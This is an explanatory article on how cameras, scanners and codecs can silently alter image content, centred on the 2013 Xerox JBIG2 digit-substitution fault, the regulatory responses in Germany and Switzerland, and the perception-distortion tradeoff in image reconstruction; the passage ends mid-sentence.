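# Hidden content alteration by machine learning in cameras, scanners and image compression

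## How a scene or a page becomes an image file

Hidden content alteration is a change that a device, a codec (a compression and decompression method) or an online service makes to what an image shows, without telling the viewer or leaving any visible sign of damage. In 2013 a Xerox office scanner produced a clean copy of a cost table in which a 65 had become an 85. The false digit was as sharp as the digits around it and had the small dent on the left side that an 8 has and a 6 lacks. The error was noticed only because the numbers in such tables normally run in ascending order. The computer scientist David Kriesel published the scans in *Xerox scanners/photocopiers randomly alter numbers in scanned documents* and attributed the error to software that stored one picture of a character and reused it for others that looked similar.

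Comparable changes occur in phone cameras, new image codecs, medical scanners and services that enlarge old footage. Some of these systems contain large generative networks, but the fault in the Xerox scanner involved no trained model. All of them process a picture at some point between the scene or page and the screen, and the picture loses information several times along the way.

### From the lens to a viewable picture

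A camera sensor is a grid of photodiodes, each of which turns light into an electrical charge. The charge measures only brightness, so manufacturers cover the grid with a mosaic of red, green and blue filters, usually in the pattern that Bryce Bayer proposed at Kodak in 1975. Each pixel then records only one of the three colours. According to *Mobile Computational Photography* (Delbracio, Kelly and colleagues, 2021), a phone's sensor measures about 5 by 4 millimetres, against 36 by 24 in many single-lens reflex cameras, and its small aperture collects about a hundredth of the light. But the phone has about a hundred times the computing power, which phone makers have used to compensate for the lost light.

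The image signal processor, the chip and software that turn raw sensor readings into a viewable picture, does much of that work. It subtracts the small false reading that pixels give in total darkness, fills in defective pixels from their neighbours and corrects the falloff of light towards the corners. Each pixel records only one of three colours, so the software then estimates the other two from nearby pixels that did record them, a step called demosaicing. Delbracio and colleagues joke in a footnote that this makes two thirds of the picture an invention, but each estimate is based on real measurements a pixel or so away.

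After that the processor estimates the colour of the light in the scene and divides it out (white balance), converts the colours to a standard scale, smooths away noise, and reduces the 10 to 14 bits of brightness that the sensor recorded for each colour to the 8 to 10 bits of the finished picture. These steps are partly a matter of taste: manufacturers employ "golden eye" experts to tune the colour tables, and cameras for Asia and South America often produce slightly more vivid pictures than those for Europe and North America. The steps also depend on assumptions about what a scene normally looks like. Delbracio and colleagues note that nearly all cameras failed to capture the dark orange of the smoky sky during the Californian wildfires of 2020.

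An expectation of this kind is a prior, an assumption about images that a system contains before it receives a particular image. Engineers can design a prior into a system, or a network can learn one from training data. A system can't really do without priors altogether. Levoy and Kainz (2025), in *Project Indigo*, their account of an experimental Adobe camera app, point out that even "zero-process" photography has to include white balance, colour correction and demosaicing to make the picture recognisable.

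In 2021 Delbracio and colleagues wrote that neural networks had made little headway in phone photography, partly because they needed too much computing and partly because they left artefacts that customers would not tolerate. That has since changed. *A Reference-Free Framework for Evaluating Single-Frame ISP Pipelines* (2026) uses as its baseline a pipeline with trained networks for both noise removal and demosaicing. It identifies those two steps as the main source of distortion, because software can reverse the tone and colour steps. In *Addressing Image Authenticity When Cameras Use Generative AI*, Masud, Punnappurath and colleagues (2026) argue instead that the risk lies in late enhancement stages, such as digital zoom and low-light brightening, because the early stages aim to recover the signal and seldom invent anything.

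The two accounts are compatible. Distortion is the measured difference between an output image and its original, so it includes simple loss of detail. For example, a noise filter that removes the weave from a jacket distorts the picture without adding anything to it. The first pipeline also has no zoom stage.

### Merging frames, and the limits of enlargement

A phone usually captures a burst of frames, aligns them with one reference frame taken close to when the user pressed the button, and merges them. Noise falls with the square root of the number of frames, so merging nine frames cuts it to a third. Google's HDR+, an early commercial method, merges two to eight frames, and the Adobe app merges up to 32. Where movement makes the frames differ, HDR+ relies mainly on the reference frame and largely ignores the others. This leaves some recorded light unused, but the merged picture contains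 only what the camera recorded.

Bursts also make one form of super-resolution possible. Super-resolution means producing an image with more pixels than the input, either from several frames or from a prior. With several frames, natural hand tremor shifts the camera slightly between exposures, so each frame samples the scene at slightly different points, and the merged image contains detail that no single frame has. Levoy and Kainz call this detail "real, not hallucinated", which is fair because it comes from extra measurements. Delbracio and colleagues put the useful limit at about twofold enlargement, and less in the dark. Beyond that, the software has to enlarge a single image, and the recorded data no longer determine the result.

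For example, suppose a better camera would have recorded a square of four pixels, each with a brightness from 0 (black) to 255 (white), but the actual camera records only their average brightness, 120.

| Possible original (top row / bottom row) | What it shows | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 120, 120 / 120, 120 | flat grey | 120 |
| 40, 200 / 40, 200 | dark stroke on the left | 120 |
| 200, 40 / 200, 40 | dark stroke on the right | 120 |
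| 40, 40 / 200, 200 | dark stroke along the top | 120 |
| 0, 160 / 160, 160 | black dot in one corner | 120 |

Four pixels with whole-number values from 0 to 255 can average exactly 120 in 10,967,981 ways (C(483,3) − 4·C(227,3)). Software that enlarges the image must replace the single value 120 with four values. Simple interpolation chooses values that blend smoothly into the surrounding pixels, so the result looks soft. A network trained on sharp photographs or printed text may instead produce a stroke, placed on whichever side its training and the neighbouring pixels make more likely. If the stroke is on the wrong side, comparing the output with the recorded data will not reveal the error, because the wrong stroke also averages to 120.

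Neighbouring pixels help narrow down those eleven million squares, because real pictures are far more regular than random numbers and most of the squares would look absurd in context. This is why enlargement from a prior works as well as it does. It goes wrong where two sensible readings differ very little. In distant print, the difference between an "i" and an "l" may be smaller than one recorded pixel, and in one example from Masud and colleagues, a text-enlarging model turned "mail" into "mall".

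That second "l" is a hallucination, meaning plausible detail in an output image that the recorded data do not support. Researchers define hallucination differently, and *CHEM* (2025) finds no consensus on a framework for detecting and quantifying it in imaging. In *Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates*, Jin, Tian and colleagues (2026) count content as hallucinated only if it comes from the reconstruction procedure or is substantially strengthened by it, looks like meaningful content rather than random noise, and is unfaithful to the true original. Blur and missing texture therefore do not count. Jin and colleagues do count visible artefacts, such as distorted structures that a viewer can often spot in the output alone, but they treat plausible false detail as a separate and subtler failure.

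A guess that happens to match the original also passes their test. Someone who has only the output cannot tell a correct guess from a wrong one, so the practical question is whether the recorded data support the detail.

Masud and colleagues, who work at Samsung and the University of Toronto, judge that most of what such modules currently add is harmless, mainly sharper edges and textures that don't change the image's meaning. They ran their experiments on public datasets and published models because the intermediate images inside a phone's processor are hard for anyone but the manufacturer to obtain. Their examples show that this kind of processing can change a word, but not how often it happens on phones.

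### Sharpening, compression and the screen

Ordinary sharpening uses only information already in the picture, with nothing taken from other pictures. In unsharp masking, the most common method, the software subtracts a blurred copy of the image from the original, leaving only edges and fine detail, and then adds a fraction of this detail back to the original. With **u** for the image, *G***u** for its blurred copy and κ for the strength, the result is **u** + κ(**u** − *G***u**). Edges gain contrast and can look harsh.

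The camera then compresses the file. Lossless compression allows exact recovery of every pixel, while lossy compression makes the file smaller by permanently discarding data, preferably data that people will not miss. *The Role of Lossy Compression in Digital Image Forensics* (Hofer, 2026) describes the steps for JPEG, still the most prominent conventional format on the web. The encoder separates brightness from colour and typically stores the colour at lower resolution, because the eye is less sensitive to it. It cuts the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and rewrites each block as a mixture of 64 wave patterns, from a flat tone to a fine checkerboard. Then it divides the strength of each pattern by a number from a table and rounds the result.

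Most of the loss happens in the rounding. If a pattern has strength 37 and its table value is 10, the division gives 3.7, the file stores 4, and the decoder multiplies back to 40. Any strength between 35 and 45 would have produced the same result. A fine pattern with strength 12 and a table value of 60 gives 0.2, which rounds to zero, so the pattern is permanently lost. The standard specifies how to decode a file but lets the encoder choose what to discard, so two JPEG files of the same scene can have lost different details.

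When JPEG discards too much, the picture turns blurry or breaks into visible blocks. Neural codecs, whose main steps are trained networks, fail differently because they reach very small file sizes partly by synthesising the parts of a picture that would take the most data to store. Hofer lists flipped digits and people who have disappeared from a background among the results.

Processing can continue after a picture is taken and first compressed. Hofer notes that social networks and messaging apps may compress an uploaded picture again, correct its colours, retouch it or apply beauty filters. Many new phone pictures contain a standard image plus a second layer that brightens the highlights on capable displays. According to Levoy and Kainz, the version a recipient gets depends on the browser or app and on the screen. Two people can therefore see different pictures when they open the same file,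 even if everything is working correctly.

### The same path in an office scanner

A scanner's subject, a flat page in even light, is easier to capture than a camera's, but the resulting image is harder to store. A typical colour page at 300 dots per inch takes up about 24 megabytes uncompressed, according to Haneda and Bouman's *Text Segmentation for MRC Document Compression* (2011). Plain JPEG suits such pages poorly because it leaves ripples around the sharp edges of letters.

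Scanner software tends to treat text separately. The typical first operation is to convert the page to pure black and white, according to *Document image processing*, an overview from the engineering association IEEE. Every pixel darker than some threshold becomes black and the rest become white, which removes the shades of grey that might have shown a faint or broken stroke. Software also straightens the page and removes isolated specks. Haneda and Bouman's method drops any connected mark of fewer than six pixels from the text layer, on the grounds that it is nearly invisible at that resolution.

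Mixed raster content, a compression scheme, splits a page into three layers: a black-and-white mask that marks where the text is, a foreground and a background. JPEG can compress the foreground and background. An encoder can compress the mask with symbol matching, which stores one bitmap for several similar-looking characters and reuses it wherever they occur. A page of text may contain hundreds of copies of the letter "e", so this saves a lot of space.

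Symbol matching also has a prior, which its designers wrote by hand. It assumes that two shapes are the same character if they match closely enough. This is nearly always true for large, clean type, but in small type a 6 and an 8 can differ by less than the tolerance, in which case the page shows a sharp image of the wrong digit.

### Damage, requested edits and hidden alteration

Familiar kinds of visible image damage, such as blur and blocks, remove information but also show roughly where it is missing. If heavy compression had turned the 65 in the cost table into a grey smudge, a reader would have gone back to the paper original.

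A requested edit can change an image far more than damage does without misleading the person who asked for it. Levoy (2026), in *An AI playground for the Project Indigo camera app*, describes an Adobe trial that puts generative editing inside a camera app, with buttons that remove background people or redraw a snapshot in pen and ink. A user who presses one of these buttons knows that the picture has changed. The sender may still deceive a recipient, but Adobe is working on attaching metadata that would disclose the edit. An edit can also make changes the user didn't request. In the same trial, a button for golden-hour lighting slightly changed a woman's face, which Levoy points out but a user who looked only at the light could miss.

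Hidden content alteration leaves no visible flaw and happens without the user asking for it. Where it begins is partly a matter of judgement, because every stage of the pipeline changes something. Hofer defines processing as any change to the image as the sensor recorded it, and manipulation as processing that changes the meaning of the image or of a detail, whether or not anyone intended it. Making a sky slightly bluer is usually harmless, but not if the picture is supposed to document smoke. Levoy and Kainz report that most phone camera apps lighten faces, smooth skin and make skies bluer. How much that matters depends on what someone later uses the photograph to establish.

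How a case is classified does not depend on how much machine learning it involves. Template matching, the simplest method, compares shapes and copies one over another. RAISR, an enlargement technique, falls in the middle. It learns a collection of small filters from pairs of coarse and fine images, then picks one for each pixel according to the direction and strength of the local edge. Generative networks, at the far end, can produce a whole face. The scanner belongs with them because it also replaces the record of a particular mark on the page with a stored pattern that fits well enough, without a visible sign of the change. The scanner case is the easiest to analyse because the false 8 is a copy of a character from elsewhere on the same page, whereas a letter drawn by a network has no single source picture to find.

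## How JBIG2 compression made Xerox scanners swap digits

The false 8 in the cost table came from JBIG2, a compression standard for pages in pure black and white. Its developers wanted it to replace CCITT G4, an older fax format, and produce smaller files, according to *Is JBIG2 soon banned?*, an article by the Swiss software company PDF Tools. JBIG2 can store a page exactly or approximately, depending on how the encoder, the software that writes the file, treats characters that look alike.

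### Storing a page as reusable symbols

With symbol matching, an encoder works through a page roughly like this:

1. It cuts the page into small patches, ideally one per character.
2. It compares each patch, pixel by pixel, with the bitmaps already in a dictionary.
3. If a stored bitmap differs from the patch by less than a set threshold, the encoder discards the patch and reuses the stored bitmap. Otherwise it adds the patch to the dictionary.
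4. It records which bitmap belongs at which position.

To display the page, the decoder copies each bitmap to its recorded positions.

Here are a 6 and an 8 on a grid five pixels wide and seven high, with 1 for black and 0 for white:

| Row | 6 | 8 | Pixels that differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 01110 | 01110 | 0 |
| 2 | 10000 | 10001 | 1 |
| 3 | 10000 | 10001 | 1 |
| 4 | 11110 | 01110 | 1 |
| 5 | 10001 | 10001 | 0 |
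| 6 | 10001 | 10001 | 0 |
| 7 | 01110 | 01110 | 0 |

The shapes differ in 3 of 35 pixels, or 8.6%. If the dictionary already contains the 8 and the threshold is 10%, the encoder drops the 6 and records another 8 in its place, so the file doesn't preserve the three-pixel difference. If the 6 had entered the dictionary first, the encoder would have replaced the 8 with a 6. ITPro's *Xerox rushes to patch number swapping scanning flaw* lists both substitutions among Kriesel's findings.

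JBIG2 can protect against this with refinement coding. The encoder still points to the stored 8, but it also saves the differences between the 8 and the scanned patch. In this example, the differences form a second grid with three 1s and thirty-two 0s, which compresses to very little data. The decoder applies these corrections to the 8 and gets back the exact 6. Specialists call the version with corrections soft pattern matching, and the version without them pattern matching and substitution. In *Xerox scanners/photocopiers randomly alter numbers in scanned documents*, Kriesel concludes that Xerox seems to have left the corrections out, though he had no access to the source code.

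An encoder can leave out refinement and still write a valid file. ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2004), an amendment to the standard that covers encoding, lists refinement separately from building the dictionary and placing the text. Kriesel points out that JBIG2, like JPEG, defines only how to decompress a file and leaves the compression to the manufacturer. An encoder can also skip the dictionary and store every pixel exactly, which takes more space.

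### Why a loose threshold is tempting

A threshold of 5% would have kept this 6 and this 8 apart. It would also have saved less space, because no two printed 6s scan quite the same. Toner spreads unevenly, dust leaves specks, and the edge of a character falls across the sensor's pixels differently each time. When the scan is converted to black and white, a pixel near the brightness cutoff can become either one.

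Suppose each pixel independently has a 3% chance of coming out wrong. Two scans of the same 6 then disagree at any given pixel with probability 2 × 0.03 × 0.97, or 5.8%, so on average they differ in two of the 35 pixels. The choice of tolerance then has these effects:

| Pixels allowed to differ | Chance that two scanned 6s match | Chance that a scanned 6 matches a scanned 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 0.003% |
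| 1 | 39% | 0.15% |
| 2 | 67% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 86% | 20% |
| 4 | 95% | 48% |

If the tolerance is raised from one pixel to three, the share of genuine 6s that match more than doubles, so the dictionary stays small. But the rate of false matches also rises, from about one in 700 to one in five. An engineer who measures file sizes will notice the savings immediately, but somebody has to compare the scanned digits with the paper original to find the false matches.

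This toy grid exaggerates the risk for ordinary print, because real characters cover more pixels, which makes it easier to tell a real difference from noise. Small print can still cover fairly few pixels, though. In 7-point Arial, which Kriesel used for a test page, a digit is about 14 pixels tall at 200 dots per inch and about 21 at 300.

A one-digit difference also makes up a smaller share of a larger patch. Four digits from this grid, with a blank column between neighbours, fill 23 by 7 pixels, or 161 pixels. If two such blocks are identical except that one has a 6 where the other has an 8, they differ in only 1.9% of their pixels, so an encoder would merge them even at the stricter 5% threshold. In *First assumptions on the xerox scan error cause*, Kriesel suspected that letters at low resolution were close to the size of the patches, so the software could exchange whole letters or even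 groups of them. He later suggested that Xerox reduce the maximum patch size.

### From a floor plan to a software patch

On 24 July 2013 Kriesel noticed that the labels on a scanned construction plan gave one room an area of about 22 square metres and the much larger room next to it an area of 14. ITPro reports one of the changes as 21.11 to 14.13. It calls the figures lengths, but the boxed labels on the plan stated areas. Three of the four digits differ, so the scanner had probably replaced all or a large part of the label.

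Kriesel compared the plan with a verified scan in another format and found wrong area figures in three places. A Xerox WorkCentre 7535 produced the same errors every time. A WorkCentre 7556 produced different ones in each of three runs, perhaps because small variations between scans changed which patches fell under the threshold. Kriesel had switched text recognition off, and the errors were in the picture itself. Text recognition software normally adds a layer of searchable text to a scan, so its errors would leave the visible digits intact.

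Kriesel reported the fault to Xerox on 25 July. None of the support staff he reached over the following days knew it could happen, although some reproduced it on their own machines. After about a week without a solution, he published his findings. According to his *Xerox scanning errors reproduced*, Xerox Germany then phoned him and admitted that it had at first thought he was joking.

Readers supplied the name JBIG2, and on 6 August one of them found a notice about character substitution in his copier's settings. The notice concerned "normal", the mode that produced smaller files than the other two, "higher" and "highest". That afternoon Kriesel had a half-hour call with Xerox vice president Rick Dastin and Xerox imaging architect Francis Tse. Kriesel writes in *Conference call with Xerox* that they confirmed that "normal" used JBIG2 and could swap characters. They also told him that the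 other two modes used a different compression method, so switching to either would solve the problem.

The next day, Dastin assured customers in *Update on Scanning Issue* that they would see no substitution at the factory settings, which meant "higher" quality and at least 200 dots per inch. On 8 August, a reader commented underneath that tests on two other models still showed substitutions at those settings. Xerox looked at the reader's images and replied that it was confident they did not show substitution, because true substitution reproduces a character pixel for pixel.

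Kriesel found exactly that a day later. On a WorkCentre 7545 set to "higher" and 300 dots per inch, sixes again came out as eights, and whole groups of digits were identical pixel by pixel. His test page had already been printed and scanned once and had small blemishes, so accurate scans of two equal digits should have differed slightly. Kriesel writes in *Xerox investigating latest mangling test findings* that he sent Xerox the page and his settings before publishing, and that Xerox then saw the same errors on its own devices.

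On 11 August Kriesel tried the remaining mode, "highest", and found false digits there as well. *All three compression modes mangling numbers on Xerox WorkCentre 7545*|Kriesel lists the file sizes as 21, 34 and 67 kilobytes, from the lowest-quality mode to the highest.

That evening Dastin conceded that neither the factory default nor the highest mode fully prevented substitution, and attributed this to a software bug. The Register (2013) noted that Xerox had earlier blamed customers for lowering the quality settings. Kriesel reports in *Xerox scanning issue fully confirmed, indeed software bug* that Dastin and Tse told him in a call soon afterwards that the bug affected all compression modes on many devices. He tested a patch on 19 August and no longer saw false digits. Xerox released the first patches three days later. By his account the bug was eight years old, and resellers' figures suggested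 that hundreds of thousands of the machines were in use.

### Why so few people noticed

Both of Kriesel's discoveries depended on luck. The room sizes looked wrong on the plan, and the cost table happened to be in ascending order. Most numbers have no such context to reveal an error. A wrong letter usually causes a misspelling, but a 65 changed to 85 still looks plausible. Even people looking for errors missed some. After Kriesel published the cost table with its false 85, readers told him that a 60 elsewhere in the same image had become an 80.

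Because the digits looked sharp, people also had no reason to check them against the paper original. Testing the machine by making a photocopy would not have revealed the fault, because, as Dastin explained, copying, printing and traditional fax didn't use this compression. The fault appeared only in certain digital files, and Xerox told customers that scans saved as TIFF were also safe.

Xerox warned in three places in a user manual that in the small-file mode "character substitution errors may occur with some originals", as a reader commenting on Dastin's update found. TechCentral.ie's *Xerox scanners found to sometimes alter numbers* reports Xerox's position that the machines had warned users about this for years. But the manuals ran to about 300 pages, and the device showed the notice only when someone changed the setting in the administration panel. Only an administrator could change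 the default permanently. Employees who later scanned documents on the machine, and the people they sent the files to, would never have seen the notice.

The name "normal" made this worse. The setting was the riskiest of the three and wasn't the factory default, but most people would take the name to mean the usual choice for ordinary documents. Somebody at the company where Kriesel first saw the errors must have selected it. In a call with Kriesel, Dastin and Tse agreed that the names could mislead. Kriesel proposed removing the method entirely, or else making users dismiss a warning for every file that used it and watermarking the result for later readers.

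Even a better warning would not have covered the other two modes, because Xerox didn't know they were unsafe. An imaging architect and a vice president had recommended them as the remedy. As far as Kriesel knew, neither the manuals nor the panel mentioned substitution in those modes. A customer who had read everything and chosen "highest" could still get false digits.

### A bug or a foreseeable result

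Xerox gave two explanations within a few days. On 8 August Dastin wrote that the issue was "not a quality problem". The company had known about the potential for substitution and offered the mode for jobs where small files mattered more, such as storing many low-quality images for visual reference or sending pages over slow connections. It expected customers to use the better modes for important numbers. Three days later Dastin blamed a software bug.

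Each explanation is reasonable for the modes it covers. In "normal" mode, substitution was a documented property of the method. In "higher" and "highest", it was a bug, because the software did something its makers believed they had excluded. Dastin's update doesn't describe the bug further. Kriesel thinks wrong encoding parameters caused a loss of information where none should have occurred.

However, the bug only made an existing weakness of the method more widespread. Lossy symbol matching will confuse similar characters whenever the threshold is loose enough, the type small enough or the page noisy enough. The introduction to the standard, ITU (2000), discusses symbol coding under the heading "Lossy coding". Kriesel seems right to have argued early on that anyone who builds a scanner around patches should think to test it with small but readable letters. His test page was a sheet of printed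 numbers, and he reports that one page was enough to reveal errors in every test he ran.

Xerox's best defence, in a list of questions and answers dated 13 August, was to blame "stress documents", which combine small type with poor legibility, stray specks or repeated scanning (Xerox, 2013). It no longer ruled out substitution at the default settings, but called it "unlikely". Repeated scanning may well have contributed to the errors of 9 August, since Kriesel's page had been scanned before. But he insists that the sixes were perfectly readable on paper. Small type is also normal in the documents where a digit matters most. One reader who commented on Dastin's update supported about 500 Xerox copiers for a large Canadian city, whose building approvals staff used them to keep engineering records.

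Xerox's fix also suggests that the fault lay in pattern matching itself. On 7 August Xerox planned a patch that would disable only the mode with the strongest compression. The patch that Kriesel tested removed pattern matching completely, although Xerox could have kept it and tightened the threshold or added the missing corrections.

Other manufacturers also used JBIG2, and in *Copy Machines*, a notice from the SANS Internet Storm Center, Shortt (2013) considered their machines likely to have the same fault. Whether they did depends on each maker's encoder, because a copier that writes JBIG2 with full corrections, or without a dictionary, produces correct digits. Neural codecs can also change digits, but they do so without a dictionary of characters from the page.

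### German and Swiss rules on scan compression

The strongest official response came from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, which has a guideline on "replacement scanning", where offices destroy the paper after scanning it. From 16 March 2015, the guideline prohibited pattern matching and substitution, as well as soft pattern matching, in such scans. Johnson (2015), in *German TR RESISCAN bans lossy JBIG2 for legally-significant content*, notes that the rule was mandatory for German federal agencies and did not mention JBIG2 by name.

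The March 2017 edition of the guideline uses the broader term "symbol coding" and again forbids it, while allowing other lossy methods. BSI, as the office is known, gives two reasons. An inexact or faulty implementation can change the meaning of a page, for example by swapping characters. Even a correct one cannot provide the necessary legal certainty, because nobody can reliably establish that the scan matches the paper in content and appearance.

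The second reason is hard to reconcile with exact refinement coding, which restores every pixel. PDF Tools objects that the problem cannot occur with lossless JBIG2, but it also sympathises with the ban because most users pay no attention to compression modes and quality parameters. A ban on the whole technique is also easier to enforce than a rule against careless use, because someone who receives a file can see that it contains corrections but cannot tell from the file alone whether the encoder saved all of them.

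The ban's scope is less clear. Kriesel's timeline describes it as a ban on JBIG2 for archiving, and PDF Tools reads it as excluding both lossless and lossy JBIG2. Johnson thinks JBIG2 without pattern matching is still allowed, which fits the wording better because the rule names pattern matching, and JBIG2 can work without it.

KOST, the Swiss coordinating agency for long-term preservation of electronic records, made a similar decision. Johnson describes it as a requirement for document managers in the Swiss government, while PDF Tools describes it as a recommendation to stop using JBIG2. PDF Tools responded by disabling the quality parameter in its software, which left only lossless compression.

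The German rule also matters under the e-government law, which lets federal authorities scan and discard paper if the process follows the state of the art and the scan matches the original in image and content. The Bundesarchiv, Germany's federal archives, says the BSI guideline can count as the state of the art. The Bundesnotarkammer, the federal chamber of notaries, has turned the guideline into concrete settings. Its *Checkliste Beratung durch Systembetreuer* (2021) specifies high-quality JPEG or TIFF, and 600 dots per inch for floor plans and site plans unless 300 is obviously enough.

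The guideline also requires quality control, and the BSI (2020) test specification forbids destroying originals before that control is complete. This protects against missing pages and illegible scans, but it would do much less against swapped digits. An inspector who checks whether a page is complete and readable will approve one with a wrong digit, and the 2017 edition allows spot checks at high volumes for documents with normal protection needs. Excluding the compression method is a more useful safeguard against this error.

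### What nobody can repair

The software update changed how machines wrote new files. It could not restore old ones, because the encoder had discarded the original image patches when it saved the page. If a bitmap of an 8 appears at twelve positions in a file, the encoder classed twelve patches as similar, but the file doesn't show which of them were 8s on the paper.

An investigator can still narrow down which characters may be wrong. One of Kriesel's readers built an interactive display that highlights every place where a page reuses the same bitmap. A bitmap that occurs only once should be a genuine scan of its own position, so the investigator can focus on the repeated ones. Checking those requires evidence from outside the image data, such as the paper original, another copy, or a total that the column should add up to. Text recognition won't reveal the error, because the software will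 read a substituted 8 as an 8.

Kriesel concluded that the reused patches have no legal value as evidence, whether or not a particular scan contains an error. In the call with Xerox, he told Tse that nobody could refute a person who disputed a JBIG2 document, and Tse agreed that it was a matter of probability. Kriesel's argument is sound about what the file alone can prove, but it goes too far as a legal conclusion, and he himself calls his legal evaluation amateurish. German courts weigh evidence freely, as the Bundesarchiv's *Gescannte Dokumente als Beweismittel in prozessualen Verfahren* (2024) explains, so a judge can consider a scan together with everything else in the case.

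It is also unclear how many machines kept producing such files. In January 2014 Xerox told an Australian reader that global patches had resolved the issue months earlier. But Xerox sold through a decentralised network and had no central list of customers. Kriesel suspected that hundreds of thousands of devices remained unpatched.

There is no public count of the harm. Kriesel warned of wrong invoices, unsafe bridges and incorrect doses of medicine, but these were possible dangers, not cases he had found. Companies that contacted him about their archives wanted to avoid publicity, in some cases even among their own employees. They also wanted to correct their files while keeping the evidence they would need to claim compensation, and he warned them that these aims could conflict.

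## Why a sharp reconstruction has to guess

Phone zoom, neural codecs, medical scanners and video upscaling all start with incomplete data, *y*, and have to output a complete image in place of the original, *x*. Many originals can fit the same *y*, as with the four pixels that averaged 120.

The posterior, p(x|y), is the probability of each possible original x given the data y. By Bayes' rule, it is proportional to p(y|x) × p(x). The first factor is the probability that the original would produce the data, and the second is the prior. Suppose a 6 and an 8 are equally likely to produce a smudge on a scan, and documents of this kind contain three 6s for every two 8s. The posterior then depends only on the prior, and is 0.6 for a 6 and 0.4 for an 8.

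A viewer normally gets a single image, so the system has to turn these probabilities into one answer.

### Averaging, choosing and drawing

Take a single pixel that, given the data, is 1 (black) with probability 0.6 and 0 (white) with probability 0.4. There are three natural rules for filling it in:

| Rule | Output | Mean squared error | Appearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average the possibilities | 0.6 | 0.24 | grey |
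| Always choose the likelier value | 1 | 0.40 | always black |
| Draw at random from the posterior | 1 in 60% of cases, 0 in 40% | 0.48 | realistic mix of black and white |

The average is off by 0.4 when the pixel is black and by 0.6 when it is white, so its mean squared error is 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24, the lowest possible. A random draw differs from the original with probability 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48. Each mismatch has a squared error of 1, so the draw's mean squared error is also 0.48, twice the minimum.

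The rules give different results on 100 smudged digits, each with a 60% chance of being a 6 and a 40% chance of being an 8. On the small grid used earlier for the Xerox fault, the two digits differ in three pixels. Averaging leaves those three pixels visibly grey. Always choosing the likelier digit produces 100 sharp sixes, of which about 40 are wrong. Drawing each digit at random with those odds produces about 60 sixes and 40 eights, as a real page would have, but about 48 of the 100 digits are wrong.

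The random draw has to be between whole digits. If software drew the three pixels separately, the squared error would be the same, but 72% of the results would be neither a 6 nor an 8. Generative networks learn which pixels go together, so their mistakes look like real characters.

Always choosing the most likely image has a different weakness, which *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* (Blau and Michaeli, 2017) demonstrates with a grid of 100 small squares. Each square contained a random handwritten digit or, in one case out of eleven, nothing. Blau and Michaeli added noise, then restored each square to its most likely original. There were 54,000 digit images, so any particular one was much less likely than a blank square. As the noise increased, more of the digits disappeared.

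### The perception–distortion tradeoff

Blau and Michaeli proved that the conflict between accuracy and realism is general. They define perceptual quality as how closely a method's outputs resemble real images in general, whether or not they match the original. An observer who sees either a real image or an output, with equal probability, can correctly say which it is with probability at most ½ + ½·d(p_X, p_X̂). Here p_X is the distribution of real images, p_X̂ is the distribution of outputs, and d is the total variation distance, which runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). In the pixel example, the best possible observer always recognises the grey average, is right 70% of the time about the constant black, and can only guess about the random draw.

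The perception–distortion function gives the smallest gap from real images that any method can achieve with an average distortion of at most D:

P(D) = min d(p_X, p_X̂), subject to E[Δ(X, X̂)] ≤ D

Δ can be any measure of the difference between the original and the output, and d can be almost any distance between distributions. By the theorem, P(D) never rises as D grows, and it is convex if d is convex in its second argument, which is true of most common choices of d.

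The proof starts from the fact that allowing more distortion only enlarges the set of permitted methods, so the smallest achievable gap cannot grow. The curve is convex because the best methods at two distortion levels can be mixed by tossing a weighted coin for each image to choose between them. The mixture's average distortion is the weighted average of the two distortions, and its gap from real images is at most the weighted average of the two gaps, so the curve never rises above a straight line between two of its points. A convex curve that starts above zero and eventually reaches zero must keep falling until it reaches zero. The curve usually starts above zero because the most accurate method generally produces outputs, such as grey pixels, that real images lack.

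For squared error, Blau and Michaeli also limit the price of perfect realism. If D_min is the lowest error of any method and D_max the lowest error of any perfectly realistic one, then

D_max ≤ 2·D_min

Drawing the reconstruction from the posterior proves this. Given the data, the original and the reconstruction are independent samples from the same distribution, so their difference has twice the variance of one sample. The variance of one sample is the mean squared error of the posterior mean, D_min.

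A reconstruction can be perfectly realistic without doubling the error. Suppose a page also contains an equal number of smudges of a second kind, which are 8s with probability 0.6. Always choosing the likelier digit now gives equal numbers of 6s and 8s, as in the originals, and gets 40% of the digits wrong instead of 48%.

Freirich, Michaeli and Meir (2021), in *A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space*, derived the exact curve for squared error, using the Wasserstein-2 distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. As *Flow Map Denoisers* (2026) states it, the lowest distortion at a realism gap of P is

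D(P) = D\* + (max{P\* − P, 0})²

where D\* is the error of the average and P\* is its gap from real images. For the single pixel, D\* and the square of P\* are both 0.24, so perfect realism costs 0.48. With both kinds of smudge the square of P\* falls to 0.16, and the cost per pixel is 0.40.

The formula also applies to blends of the average and the random draw. An equal blend gives a pixel of 0.8 or 0.3, with an error of 0.30. This closes half the realism gap with a quarter of the extra error that a full random draw would add. Removing the remaining grey, which is the only sign that the pixel is uncertain, adds the other three quarters.

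Real algorithms show a similar pattern. Blau and Michaeli compared 16 algorithms that enlarge photographs fourfold and found none that had both the lowest distortion and the best perceptual quality, under any of six distortion measures. The most realistic algorithms had nearly double the mean squared error of the most accurate ones.

The tradeoff fades as the data come closer to determining the answer:

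| Probability of the likelier value | Error of the average | Error of always choosing it | Error of drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.01 | 0.0198 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At a probability of 0.99, even the average looks sharp, because a pixel of 0.99 is almost indistinguishable from black. Making the image realistic then adds very little error, but about one pixel in a hundred is still wrong, with no grey to show where.

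These theorems concern averages over many images, so they can't be used to find the wrong digit in a particular picture. They also don't imply that a blurry image is accurate, since a poor method can produce images that are both blurry and wrong. Perfect realism alone guarantees very little, because, as Blau and Michaeli point out, a program could achieve it by ignoring the data and returning random photographs.

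### The same tradeoff in compression

In compression, file size adds a third quantity. Claude Shannon's rate-distortion theory gives the fewest bits that can keep average distortion below a chosen level. Matsumoto had already defined a three-way tradeoff in *Introducing the Perception-Distortion Tradeoff into the Rate-Distortion Theory of General Information Sources* (2018) when Blau and Michaeli (2019), in *Rethinking Lossy Compression*, worked out its general properties. Their function is

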